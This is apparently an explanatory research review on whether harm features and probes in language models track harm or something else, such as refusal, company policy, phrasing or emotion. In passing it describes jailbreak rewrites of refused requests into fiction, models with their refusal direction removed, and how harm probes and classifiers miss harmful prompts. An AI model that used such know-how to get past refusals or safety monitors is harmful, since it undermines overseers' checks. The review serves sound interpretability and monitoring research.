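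Labels also failed to distinguish similar units. Five units in layer 18 had labels about different aspects of coffee, such as cafés, drinks and cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases for each label, such as "WiFi" for cafés and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee. The unit with the matching label was the most active of the five on only two lists, when random matching would give one on average. Across all layers, more than 150 labels mentioned coffee. Three units had identical labels but responded differently to the same text and had different effects when amplified. Two studies that each report a "harmful content" feature may therefore have found quite different features.

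The worst mismatches involved units that were almost always active. One unit in layer 15 had a label about climate change but was active on 96.67 percent of tokens. Even if it were active on every token about climate change, the Bayes factor would be only about 1.03 (1 divided by 0.967), so its activity is almost no evidence that the text is about climate change. Its strongest activations might still occur on text about climate change, which would explain the label.

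Ronge and colleagues did not have the resources to test a representative sample, so we can't infer from their study how common these failures are, or conclude that most labels are wrong. They argue that for safety-critical uses, a few easily found failures are cause for concern. That seems right for any unit that a company intends to rely on, because the good units could not be told from the bad ones by their labels.

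### What harmful prompts share with maths problems

A feature might also respond to harmless text because it is part of something that nearly all prompts share. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for this in open Llama and Qwen models, using 5,000 maths problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen.

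For each set of prompts, they found the directions that accounted for most of the total squared length of the activations, then measured how far the directions for two sets overlapped:

overlap = Σ (cosine between direction *i* of one set and direction *j* of the other)² / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The sum covers every pair of directions. Suppose each set has 10 directions in a space of 100 dimensions. If the sets share four directions and all the others are at right angles, the overlap is 4/10, or 0.4. Two random sets of 10 directions have an expected overlap of 10/100, or 0.1.

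Maths problems and harmful prompts overlapped more than this random baseline, and in some cases more than the two harmful collections overlapped with each other. The result also held in one Qwen model when the researchers replaced the maths problems with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal.

When a study finds a component common to different harms, some or all of that component may be common to every prompt, including harmless ones.

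However, Ponkshe and colleagues could not have detected a harm direction along which activations vary only a little. Suppose each activation in a toy model consists of two numbers. The first ranges evenly from −10 to 10 for all prompts, while the second is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for maths problems. The first number accounts for 97 percent of the total squared length in both sets. If the researchers keep only enough directions to account for 90 percent, they keep only the first number for each set, and the overlap is 1 even though the second number separates the two sets perfectly.

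Like Shah and colleagues, they did not subtract an average first, so a large component common to all prompts, perhaps from the chat format, would raise the overlap between any two sets. The two harmful collections also differ in form. BeaverTails contains questions and answers, while ToxiGen contains statements, so a low overlap between them need not mean that the model represents their harm differently.

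Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can strongly affect refusal in a particular model. They dispute the stronger idea, which some defences against harmful retraining assume, that a stable region encodes only safety. Their results count against that idea, but their conclusion that safety is "not linearly separable" is too strong, because Schwarz's readouts, trained on the same general kind of activations, separated closely matched harmful and harmless requests.

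### The dead salmon

A famous neuroscience experiment shows that a method can detect an effect where none exists. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found points in its brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations.

Testing many points without correcting for the number of tests produces false positives. If a scan has 10,000 points and each has a 5 percent chance of looking significant by accident, about 500 will. A researcher who tests the 16,384 units of an autoencoder for a link with harm should expect about 800 to pass the same threshold, even if none is linked to harm. Standard corrections for the number of tests solve this problem.

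*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a harder version of the problem, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the same method produces in an untrained network. The remedy is a null control, in which researchers run the whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism they are studying. For a language model, they can keep the architecture and replace some or all of the learned weights with random ones.

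The paper reports three such tests, each with 100 randomised networks. BERT and Pythia are small, older language models. R² is the share of the variation that a probe explains.

| What the probe reads | Model | Without the null control | With the null control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer beats guessing by a wide margin | No layer is significantly better than the random networks |
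| Parts of speech | BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia 160M | R² is about 0.45 before the first layer | R² is about 0.38 after random layers, and the trained final layers are significantly better |

A probe on a random network can do well at telling good reviews from bad ones because the network still gives different words different activations. The probe can learn that "dreadful" tends to occur in bad reviews, even though the network has computed nothing about sentiment. Harm probes have the same problem. Wang and colleagues could usually tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones just by counting words and short phrases, so a probe on a random network would probably do well at that task too.

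The statistical test is simple:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (number of random networks + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 are enough to get below 0.05.

The test measures what the trained model adds to the information already available from the words. Much of the information is available that way, so a layer that fails the test may still contain it. A trained model that represented only refusal or alarm would pass, because it would also beat a random network at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Null controls can therefore rule out artefacts of the method, but not other interpretations of the feature.

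Autoencoder labels have the same weakness as probes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on randomised versions of them. In many settings, the interpretability scores were similar for both. This may be because a unit that responds to one word is easy to label and predict even if the network has learned nothing. A good score therefore shows that a label predicts a unit's activity, but not that the unit represents something the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with random networks and separately measuring how abstract features are.

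### Useful without being specific

Harm features can be useful as a first filter even if they often respond to harmless text. The feature in the earlier base-rate example would have worked well in that role, although most of the prompts it flagged were harmless.

Exploration is another reasonable use, because a loose label is good enough to suggest where to look next. Templeton and colleagues searched for features by giving the model several prompts on a theme and "negative" prompts without it, then keeping the features active only on the themed prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its proposed framework because the purpose of such work is to produce hypotheses.

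Ronge and colleagues similarly argue that steering could be accepted as a way to control models on evidence from trials, as regulators approve medicines without a full account of how each one works. But this defence depends on running those trials, and the effects of steering in their own study varied a lot with its strength. Slightly amplifying a tennis unit changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger setting changed it to tennis.

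If a feature is often active on harmless text, "harm" is at best an incomplete description of what it represents, no matter how many harmful prompts it catches. An auditor who sees the feature active also can't conclude that the model has recognised something as harmful.

Even if a feature responded only to harm, the model might not use it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's behavior. A probe could still read gender from it without error, and the same could be true of a neuron that registered harm.

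## Could the shared feature track refusal, policy or wording instead of harm?

A model with safety training refuses most harmful prompts in a test set and answers most harmless ones. A feature that tracked an upcoming refusal would therefore give nearly the same results as one that tracked harm. In 2024, researchers found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction, so a single refusal feature could plausibly cover many kinds of harm.

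Suppose a toy model has two numbers per token, the first for harm and the second for refusal. Harmful requests that the model refuses average (3, 4), and harmless requests that it answers average (0, 0). The difference of means is (3, 4), and requests score as follows along it:

| Request | Activation | Activity along the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (3, 4) | 5 |
| Harmless, refused | (0, 4) | 3.2 |
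| Harmful, answered | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| Harmless, answered | (0, 0) | 0 |

A direction that tracks refusal ranks a harmless request that the model refuses above a harmful one that it answers. A researcher might still mistake it for a harm direction if the test set contains only refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, because harm and refusal then coincide in every example.

### Four groups of prompts

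Zhao and colleagues added the two missing groups, harmful instructions that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds to close the user's turn. They had noticed that a model may stop refusing a harmful prompt if these markers are missing, which suggests that the refusal forms while the model processes the markers.

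At each position, they located the cluster of refused harmful instructions and the cluster of answered harmless ones. Then they checked which cluster the two unusual groups were closer to:

| Group | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

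The activations therefore group by harm at the end of the instruction and by the model's response at the end of the prompt. The first position gives a harmfulness direction, and the second gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular.

Clustering alone doesn't show that the earlier position represents harm. The harmful prompts may have had a similar style whether or not the model answered them, and that would also put them in one cluster.

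### Asking the model about harm

Steering with either direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a reply-inversion test. They put the instruction into a sentence about what the user wants and then asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" If it could, the model had to answer "Certainly", a word that normally opens a helpful reply. Otherwise it had to answer "No".

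| The user wants to... | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The "Certainly" for the cake is the most informative result. A direction that merely produced refusals would not lead the model to say it.

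The unchanged "No" for the cake is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement. Adding the direction also produced "No" for the bomb, so it may push the model towards "No" regardless of the model's judgement.

The test also doesn't show what the harmfulness direction represents. If steering made the model represent baking as dangerous, like climbing a cliff without a rope, "Certainly" would be a reasonable answer to the question. A direction for crime or rule-breaking might also produce that answer. Park and colleagues used the same question to test their category remainders, so those results have the same limit.

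The direction may simply favour "Certainly" over "No". Adding it would then give "Certainly" and subtracting it would give "No", as in the table. This could be checked by asking whether the prompt is harmless, since adding a harmfulness direction should then change the answer for the cake from "Certainly" to "No". Asking whether the activity is risky or illegal would show how broad the direction is.

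### Which direction the harms share

Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions are more alike across categories of harm than harmfulness directions are. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a forum post about another model, similarly reports that the directions for different harms share some structure but do not converge on a single direction.

Zhao and colleagues' results are good evidence that models represent something like harm separately from refusal, but they weaken the case that this representation is the same for every harm. If a study finds nearly identical directions for malware, racism and fraud, that result fits refusal better than harmfulness. There is most reason to suspect refusal when the researchers read the activations at the end of the whole prompt, which is the conventional place.

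*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, but steering along any of them has a similar effect, making the model refuse more often. So similar effects from steering do not show that two directions represent the same thing.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares the direction for refusing harmful requests with the direction for refusing harmless ones. In one layer, the cosine similarity between them was 0.41, but it should have been much higher if both directions represented only refusal. The gap could come from harm, which the usual contrast mixes with refusal, or from differences in topic between the two sets of requests.

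### Models that no longer refuse

Researchers have now applied the design that Salomons and colleagues used for pain to refusal, using models that answer harmful prompts. When Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful instructions, the internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared 12 small models from four families, with three versions in each family: a base model without safety training, a safety-trained model, and a copy of the safety-trained model from which other people had removed the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find a direction for each model. On new prompts, these directions ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 98 percent of the time on average. Removing the refusal direction from a model changed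 this figure by at most 0.3 percentage points.

In three of the four families, a direction from the base model worked almost as well in the other two versions, so an upcoming refusal cannot explain the whole result. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that safety training connects separate categories of harm, but here one direction worked on several sets of harmful prompts before any such training. Both can be true if this direction detects something simpler than harm.

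The direction also depended heavily on how Llorente-Saguer read the activations. One method took each activation's highest value across the prompt, and the other took the activations at the last token. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts well, but their directions were 73 degrees apart. Removing the last-token direction barely reduced the other method's accuracy. He concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the reading method, not a unique feature that the model uses.

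Training can change how separate harm and refusal are in a language model. *HARC* (2026) presents a training method that couples the harm and refusal directions to make models safer. Researchers studying a model trained this way would have to separate harm from refusal again.

### Rules without harm

A feature might instead track whether the assistant's rules restrict a request. This differs from refusal because a model can answer a request that its rules forbid. It also differs from harm because some rules, such as those behind CatQA's categories for retirement planning and political lobbying, have purposes other than preventing harm.

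One way to find such cases is to sort refusals by the reason the model gives. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) proposes separating refusals based on policy, such as those that cite a provider's rules, from those based on ethics. It acknowledges that the two overlap, since ethical values shape the rules. The stated reason for a refusal may also differ from its actual cause, so researchers would still need to look inside the model.

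*Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs*, a forum post, compared three categories (safety, law-breaking and policy), using ten malicious and ten benign prompts for each, and found a different direction for each category. But the prompts presumably also differed in topic, which could produce different directions even if the model did not distinguish rules from harms.

Political censorship is a cleaner test because a question about the Tiananmen Square protests harms nobody, but some Chinese models will not answer it properly. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared a direction for politically sensitive questions with one for harmful requests. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.05 in models from three laboratories, so the harm directions in those models are unlikely to represent restricted content in general. In a model from a fourth laboratory,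 it reached 0.93. A feature found in that model with harmful prompts might well be active on questions about Tiananmen too, in which case the label "harm" would be wrong.

Frank also trained probes on five sensitive topics and tested them on a sixth. Across eight models, average accuracy in each model's best layer ranged from 94 to 100 percent. Transfer between varied topics is often taken as a sign of a general concept, but these topics share a political restriction rather than a harm.

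The questions connected with the Chinese Communist Party may have something even simpler in common, which is that they are about China. The comparison questions were on unrelated topics, so a probe that only detected whether a question was about China might have done just as well. Harm probes face the same difficulty, but the rival explanation is easy to see in this case.

### A gate or a concept?

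*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, October 2026) describes a feature that seems to fit the policy reading. Swain and Dutta looked for features that were more active on harmful prompts that a model refused than on harmless ones. They switched each feature off and counted how many refusals turned into harmful answers. For ten features of Gemma 2 2B, they then used Gemini 3.0 Flash to compare the replies before and after the feature was switched off and name its function.

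Gemini named one of these features "Broad Spectrum Content Moderation Gate". Switching it off reversed 64 percent of the refusals tested, and the requests covered nearly every category of harm, from ethnic stereotypes and drug purchases to deepfakes and cryptocurrency scams. Other features were narrower. One concerned disclosing confidential information, and switching it off reversed 85 percent of the refusals tested. Another concerned spreading harmful material, and nearly all its requests began with "share" or "spread".

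Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, uses "gate" for a component that influences whether later parts of the model begin to promote a refusal. Calling a component a gate is a weaker claim than calling it a concept, since a gate need not contain the policy itself. In Qwen3-8B, the signal for sensitive content forms in layers 15 and 16, and the gate is a single component in layer 17. It contributes less than 1 percent of the final push towards refusal, but when Frank disabled it, five of the six later components he tested contributed less.

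A gate for refusals and a concept of harm make different predictions:

| Test | Gate for refusals | Concept of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request that the model answers | Weak or inactive | Active |
| A harmless request that the model refuses under a company rule | Active | Inactive |
| A news report of a murder, to be summarised | Inactive | Active |
| Switching the feature off, then asking whether a request could cause harm | Same answer | The answer may change |

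Swain and Dutta used an automated attack to rewrite refused harmful requests as fiction, technical documents or educational material until the model complied. The rewritten requests asked for the same things, but the moderation gate's average activity fell from 101.5 to 30.2. A concept of harm should have stayed active, so the drop suggests that the feature is a gate rather than a concept of harm. This evidence is not decisive, because the rewriting also changed the wording, and a feature that depended on the wording of direct requests would also have become less active.

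The feature's name is less certain than the measurements. Gemini based the name on requests that were all both harmful and refused, so it had no examples that could separate harm from refusal. Switching off a concept of harm could also stop refusals if the model uses that concept to decide when to refuse. Refusals were also hard to label because Gemma 2 2B is a base model, which tends to "refuse" by changing the subject or repeating the prompt. When three AI judges labelled its responses, each pair agreed on only 86 to 91 percent of refusals.

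Such names can be misleading. Gemini called a second broad feature "Broad-Spectrum Safety Sentinel", but it was only 1.09 times as active on refused prompts as on harmless ones. When the attack rewrote the requests, the feature's average activity rose from 1.3 to 24.3. Swain and Dutta attribute such increases to the rewritten prompts being longer and more structured. The feature may therefore respond to the form of a document.

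### Probes that respond to phrasing

Wording can also create a shared feature when no refusal or rule is involved. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested still flagged most harmful prompts after the prompts were rewritten to be harmless, such as by replacing "bomb" with "bread".

Wang and colleagues identified two kinds of cue. Instruction patterns are the typical phrasing and structure of harmful test prompts, and the rewrites had kept these patterns. Trigger words are terms that often occur in harmful prompts. The researchers tested trigger words with the harmless half of XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of these questions as harmful.

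Two further checks help to separate wording from refusal. Probes on base models were about as accurate on familiar datasets as probes on safety-trained models, and failed about as badly on new ones, so safety training cannot be the main cause of this pattern. Probes on the first layer were also 94 to 98 percent accurate on familiar data. At that depth the model has done little more than look up the words, so these probes are unlikely to be detecting a sophisticated judgement of harm.

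A difference as small as a full stop can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer found that all the prompts in AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions, end with a full stop, while the ordinary instructions in Alpaca almost never do. A classifier that used only the final punctuation ranked an AdvBench prompt above an Alpaca prompt more than 99 percent of the time. He removed the punctuation before taking measurements. If a study kept it and read activations at the last token of the instruction, it would be comparing full stops with words.

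Full stops can't explain all of Wang and colleagues' results, though. HarmBench prompts don't end with them, and the probes still flagged 64 to 79 percent of the harmless rewrites of those prompts.

Even the refusal direction may partly reflect phrasing. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, another forum post, argues that it measures how closely a prompt resembles a typical instruction. Rare words such as "ransomware" make a prompt less typical, while the prompts for the most severe harms in one test set happen to use standard openings such as "Write a tutorial". If this is right, the direction could appear to be linked to the severity of a harm without representing severity.

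### Controls for wording

Matched pairs remove instruction patterns but not necessarily trigger words, because the harmful half of a pair often contains the more alarming vocabulary. Harmless requests with alarming words cover that gap, and harmful requests in bland language complete the design:

| Request | Alarming word | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a frozen Python process? | Yes | No |
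| How do I kill my neighbour's dog? | Yes | Yes |
| How do I restart a frozen Python process? | No | No |
| How do I keep collecting my late aunt's pension? | No | Yes |

A feature for trigger words should be active on both requests that contain "kill". A feature for the "How do I" form should be active on all four requests. A harm feature should be active only on the requests about the dog and the pension. With many such sets, researchers could also check whether a probe beats a classifier that only counts words.

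Results so far tend to get worse as the harmful and harmless prompts become more alike. Llorente-Saguer's direction ranked harmful prompts above the harmless XSTest questions at least 97.5 percent of the time on average, but the harmful prompts came from other datasets. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* did less well when both kinds of prompt came from XSTest, and Schwarz's broad harm direction did worse still on pairs about the same topic. The models and methods differ, so the decline doesn't reliably measure how much wording contributes, but we would expect it if wording had inflated the results on the easier comparisons.

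A classifier can also rank prompts well but miss most harmful ones at a fixed threshold. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with nine billion parameters. It ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 94 percent of the time, but caught only 30 percent of harmful prompts when he set the threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless ones.

The test controls for wording but not for refusal. A safety-trained model will probably refuse to help with the dog and the pension and answer both questions about Python, so a feature that tracks refusal would pass. Researchers can separate harm from refusal by giving the same four requests to a copy of the model with the refusal direction removed. They would also need to include harmless requests that company rules forbid, since a feature that tracks policy could otherwise still pass.

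## Could it track danger, emotion or importance instead of harm?

A feature could pass every check on wording, refusal and policy and still respond to something other than harm. Harmful prompts also tend to be dangerous, upsetting or important, so a feature that tracked danger, emotion or importance would be active on most of them. Neuroscientists who study pain can ask volunteers how much each jab or sound stands out, then match painful stimuli with painless ones that stand out equally, but it is less clear what to match when studying a language model.

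### What salience could mean in a language model

A sudden noise stands out to people partly because they have bodies to protect. A language model has no body, and it processes every token it receives, so nothing obviously corresponds to a stimulus that demands attention. At least five properties could play that role, and none is an agreed equivalent:

| Property | How to measure it | Example of a high value without harm |
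|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Human ratings of how intense a text is, or activity along a direction fitted to such ratings | A wedding speech |
| Stakes | Ratings of how much depends on the answer, or a probe trained on them | A question about a child's dose of medicine |
| Surprise | How improbable the model found each token | A misspelt surname |
| Size | How large the activations are, or how much attention a token receives | The first token of a text |
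| Importance | Which facts survive when the model writes a short summary | The date of a meeting |

Arousal and stakes are easy to confuse, but a text can be emotional even when little is at stake. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, call an interaction high-stakes if the model's answer could have substantial real-world consequences, as medical advice can. They had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes texts in many tones. One low-stakes example is a complaint that everybody is waiting "in agony" while friends argue about where to have dinner. One high-stakes example is an angry complaint about negligence at a construction site.

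Their probes on Llama 3.3 70B also worked on texts from other sources, including medical notes. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes ones. That is too few for the probe to be the only monitor, but it shows that the activations contain information about stakes. A feature that tracked stakes would be active on both a poisoner's and a worried patient's question about a drug.

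Surprise has an exact definition:

surprisal of a token = −log₂ P(token | the tokens before it)

A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Psychologists often assume that people take longer to process words with higher surprisal. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that different models give substantially different surprisal values, and that larger models do not necessarily predict human reading times better.

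Surprisal also has little to do with alarm. In "he raised the gun and pulled the trigger", the last word is easy to predict, so its surprisal is low, though the sentence is alarming. Surprisal can also be measured in several ways. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) looks separately for the surprisal of the latest token, that of the token before it, and that of the latest token relative to how uncertain the model was.

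Activation size is probably the worst measure of importance, although it sounds like the most literal one. In many models, a few tokens have some activations that are far larger than the rest. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), these occur on the first token or on other tokens with little meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that they stay nearly constant and work more like fixed parameters of the model than like responses to the text. Some tokens also attract a disproportionate share of the model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens), regardless of their relevance.

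Researchers can use behaviour alone to measure which information a model treats as important. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compares summaries of different lengths from 13 models by checking which questions about the original text each summary can still answer. The models prioritised similar information, but their priorities were only weakly related to what people considered important.

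A study can rule out one of these properties without ruling out the others. For example, harmful and harmless prompts could have the same average surprisal even if the harmful ones were far more emotional.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed work on any of these rivals concerns emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write short stories in which a character feels each one, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. That gave 1,200 stories per emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then calculated a direction for each emotion:

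emotion vector = (average for that emotion's stories) − (average across all the emotions)

Finally, they removed the directions along which emotionally neutral transcripts varied most, because unrelated properties of a text could otherwise affect the vectors.

The vectors differed mainly along two axes. The first accounted for 26 percent of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15 percent and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. In an earlier study, people had rated 45 of the same emotions for valence and arousal. Positions on the first axis correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this especially surprising, since word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that represent single words) might show a similar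 structure.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, also describes a test of whether the vectors respond to meaning or only to vocabulary. In the prompt, a user says how many milligrams of Tylenol, a common painkiller, they have just taken for back pain, and only that number changes. As the dose became life-threatening, the "afraid" vector grew more active and the "calm" vector less active.

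In another version, the user feels great, says the pain is gone and asks for more. A "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, but only in the later layers. The user is not frightened, so the vector seems to track the danger of the situation instead of the user's mood.

A steady rise with a number can be an artefact of how researchers choose what to measure. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined neurons whose activity appeared to rise steadily with the size of a number. In every model, a selection method that did not assume a particular shape of response found neurons that were most active at a middle value. This objection is weaker against the "afraid" vector, because Sofroniew and colleagues derived it from stories rather than doses.

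### Why emotion is a live rival

The overdose is dangerous, but nobody involved intends harm. A feature that behaved like the "afraid" vector would be active there, and probably also on requests for bombs and poisons. If a test set contained only those requests and some ordinary instructions, the feature would look like a harm feature.

Emotion vectors are sometimes active on harmful requests. In one transcript, a user asks for ways to maximise engagement with a game among young, lower-income players who spend heavily on its chance-based features. The "anger" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning about the harm this could do. Emotion vectors can also be active when there is no harm. In a coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model's reasoning turned to the 501,000 tokens it had already used. Sofroniew and colleagues found such cases among the 50 transcripts,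 out of more than 6,000, with the highest average activity for each vector, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

The model's stated preferences are further evidence of this. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, some of them unsafe, such as helping somebody defraud elderly people of their savings. The more strongly an activity activated the "hostile" vector, the less the model tended to choose it, with a correlation of −0.74. The "hostile" vector might well separate harmful activities from harmless ones on a list like this.

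The "anger" vector may be active on the gambling request because the model has already represented the request as harmful. A harm feature would then be active at the same time but for a different reason, so none of this shows that harm reduces to emotion.

Researchers cannot at present convincingly test whether a harm direction tracks arousal by removing arousal from it, because their measures of arousal are too weak. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, fitted valence and arousal axes to emotion vectors in three open models. They then compared the axes for Llama 3.1 8B with human ratings of 44,728 single words. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the arousal ratings (0.23²). They attribute the difference to missing context, since it is hard to judge from a single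 word how intense a situation is. Even if a harm direction still detected harm after researchers removed such an axis, it could contain plenty of arousal.

Another gap is that neither team's arousal axis measures whether a text is emotional at all, which may be the simplest alternative explanation to harm. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average of all the emotions, which cancels anything that emotional texts have in common, just as comparing harms with one another cancels what the harms share. Sun, Yan and colleagues began by subtracting neutral text, but later subtracted the average emotion too. Both axes therefore measure whether a text is more like outrage than nostalgia.

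Arousal is also connected with refusal. When Sun, Yan and colleagues raised arousal in Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5 to 59.5 percent, and when they lowered it by the same amount, refusals rose to 93.5 percent. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model refused requests because they were alarming. They suggest that words such as "can't" and "sorry" are unpleasant and low in arousal, so steering arousal changes how likely the model is to produce them. A direction that contrasts refused prompts with answered ones could still partly reflect arousal.

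### One direction for five kinds of pain

The most carefully controlled study of a concept that is easily confused with others is about pain, not harm. *The Pain Axis* (September 2026) tests whether a language model has a single direction shared by different kinds of pain. The researchers used 25 open models from five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote sentences about five kinds of pain: physical, psychological (such as grief), social (such as humiliation), moral (being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (such as repeated failure).

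Five sets of control sentences, each sharing something with pain, covered fear, other negative emotions, bad states of the world, bodily sensations that do not hurt, and neutral statements. The pain direction was the average activation on the pain sentences minus the average on all the controls, after the researchers had removed the directions along which the controls varied most. This is a much stricter comparison than harmful prompts against ordinary instructions, because the controls being subtracted include fear and anger.

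The sentences came in two versions, one written to a rigid template and one in natural language. On held-out sentences, the direction from the natural-language version ranked a pain sentence above a control 91 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 85 to 94 percent for the template direction. Both directions also separated pain from intense but pleasant experiences in every model, so arousal alone cannot explain the results. Unpleasant intensity still could if the fear sentences are less intense than the pain sentences. Yarkoni raised the same objection to the human studies.

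Vocabulary accounts for much of the separation. The same method applied to word embeddings, which ignore context, ranked the natural-language sentences correctly 84 to 88 percent of the time. But the directions from the two versions of the sentences were less similar in the embeddings, with an average cosine of 0.14 to 0.30, compared with 0.61 in the language models.

The most informative controls were "numb" sentences, which describe injuries and state that the person feels no pain. On a scale where 0 is the average of the original sentences, pain sentences scored between about 0.7 and 0.9, and numb sentences between about −0.4 and 0.3. In every model, the numb sentences scored below the pain sentences and above all the other controls. The direction therefore responds partly to injury, though much more to painful injury. The researchers suggest that the model may not have fully processed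 the "no pain" by the final token, where they took the reading. When they averaged over all the tokens, the numb sentences moved closer to the other controls.

How distinct the pain direction looks depends heavily on the comparison set:

| Pair of directions | Cosine with the study's own method | Cosine when every direction uses a neutral baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pain and fear | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Pain and negative emotion | 0.21 | 0.77 |

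With a neutral baseline, pain was closer to negative emotion (0.77) than fear was (0.66). The values in the first column are low partly because that method subtracts the fear and negative-emotion sentences when building the pain direction. Both columns are correct, but a typical harm study uses something like a neutral baseline, comparing harmful prompts with bland ones, so we should expect its harm direction to contain a lot of negative emotion.

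The researchers would not have found the pain direction by relying on feature labels. They first searched the labelled sparse autoencoder features of three models and kept 110 that differed consistently between pain and control sentences, but none reliably tracked pain. Of seven features with labels such as "pain and discomfort", only one was active in any of the 15 comparisons, and it was active in at most two. Yet all three models completed every physical-pain sentence with "Pain", so the models did contain the information. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

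### Whose pain?

The researchers also tested the pain direction on 420 short conversations, reading the activations just before the model's reply. In some, the user insulted, threatened or dismissed the model. In others, the user described their own suffering. The scores below are averages over the 25 models, in standard deviations from each model's average:

| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
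|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| The user's suffering | −0.60 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

The pain direction was more active for harm aimed at the model than for the user's suffering in all 25 models, while fear and negative emotion showed the reverse on average. This is good evidence that the direction is not just negative emotion. It would also be a strange pain detector, since conversations about the user's physical pain, such as a broken arm or a kidney stone, scored lowest of all 21 categories, at −1.43.

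The two kinds of conversation differ in content as well as target, since one contains hostility and the other grief and illness. To separate the effect of content from that of target, the researchers had users aim the same insults at themselves. Activity along the pain direction fell from 0.58 to 0.12, so the target matters even when the wording hardly changes. They then swapped the roles, so that the assistant spoke all the user's lines and the user was about to reply. The results were nearly the same, which suggests that the direction concerns whoever speaks next, not just the assistant.

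An independent test gave a more mixed result. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) presented the same 20 insults and threats as aimed at the assistant, a coworker or the user. In the late layer where the pain direction was taken from, they had less effect when aimed at the assistant than when aimed at the coworker or the user. In some earlier layers, they had the most effect when aimed at the assistant. This was clearest in the largest of the three models, where it happened in 15 of 64 layers.

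Ferrara also found that first-person pain sentences produced about twice as much activity as third-person ones, but most of the direction reflected pain content common to both. A harm feature could similarly depend on perspective, and respond differently to a user planning a fraud and a user who has just lost money to one.

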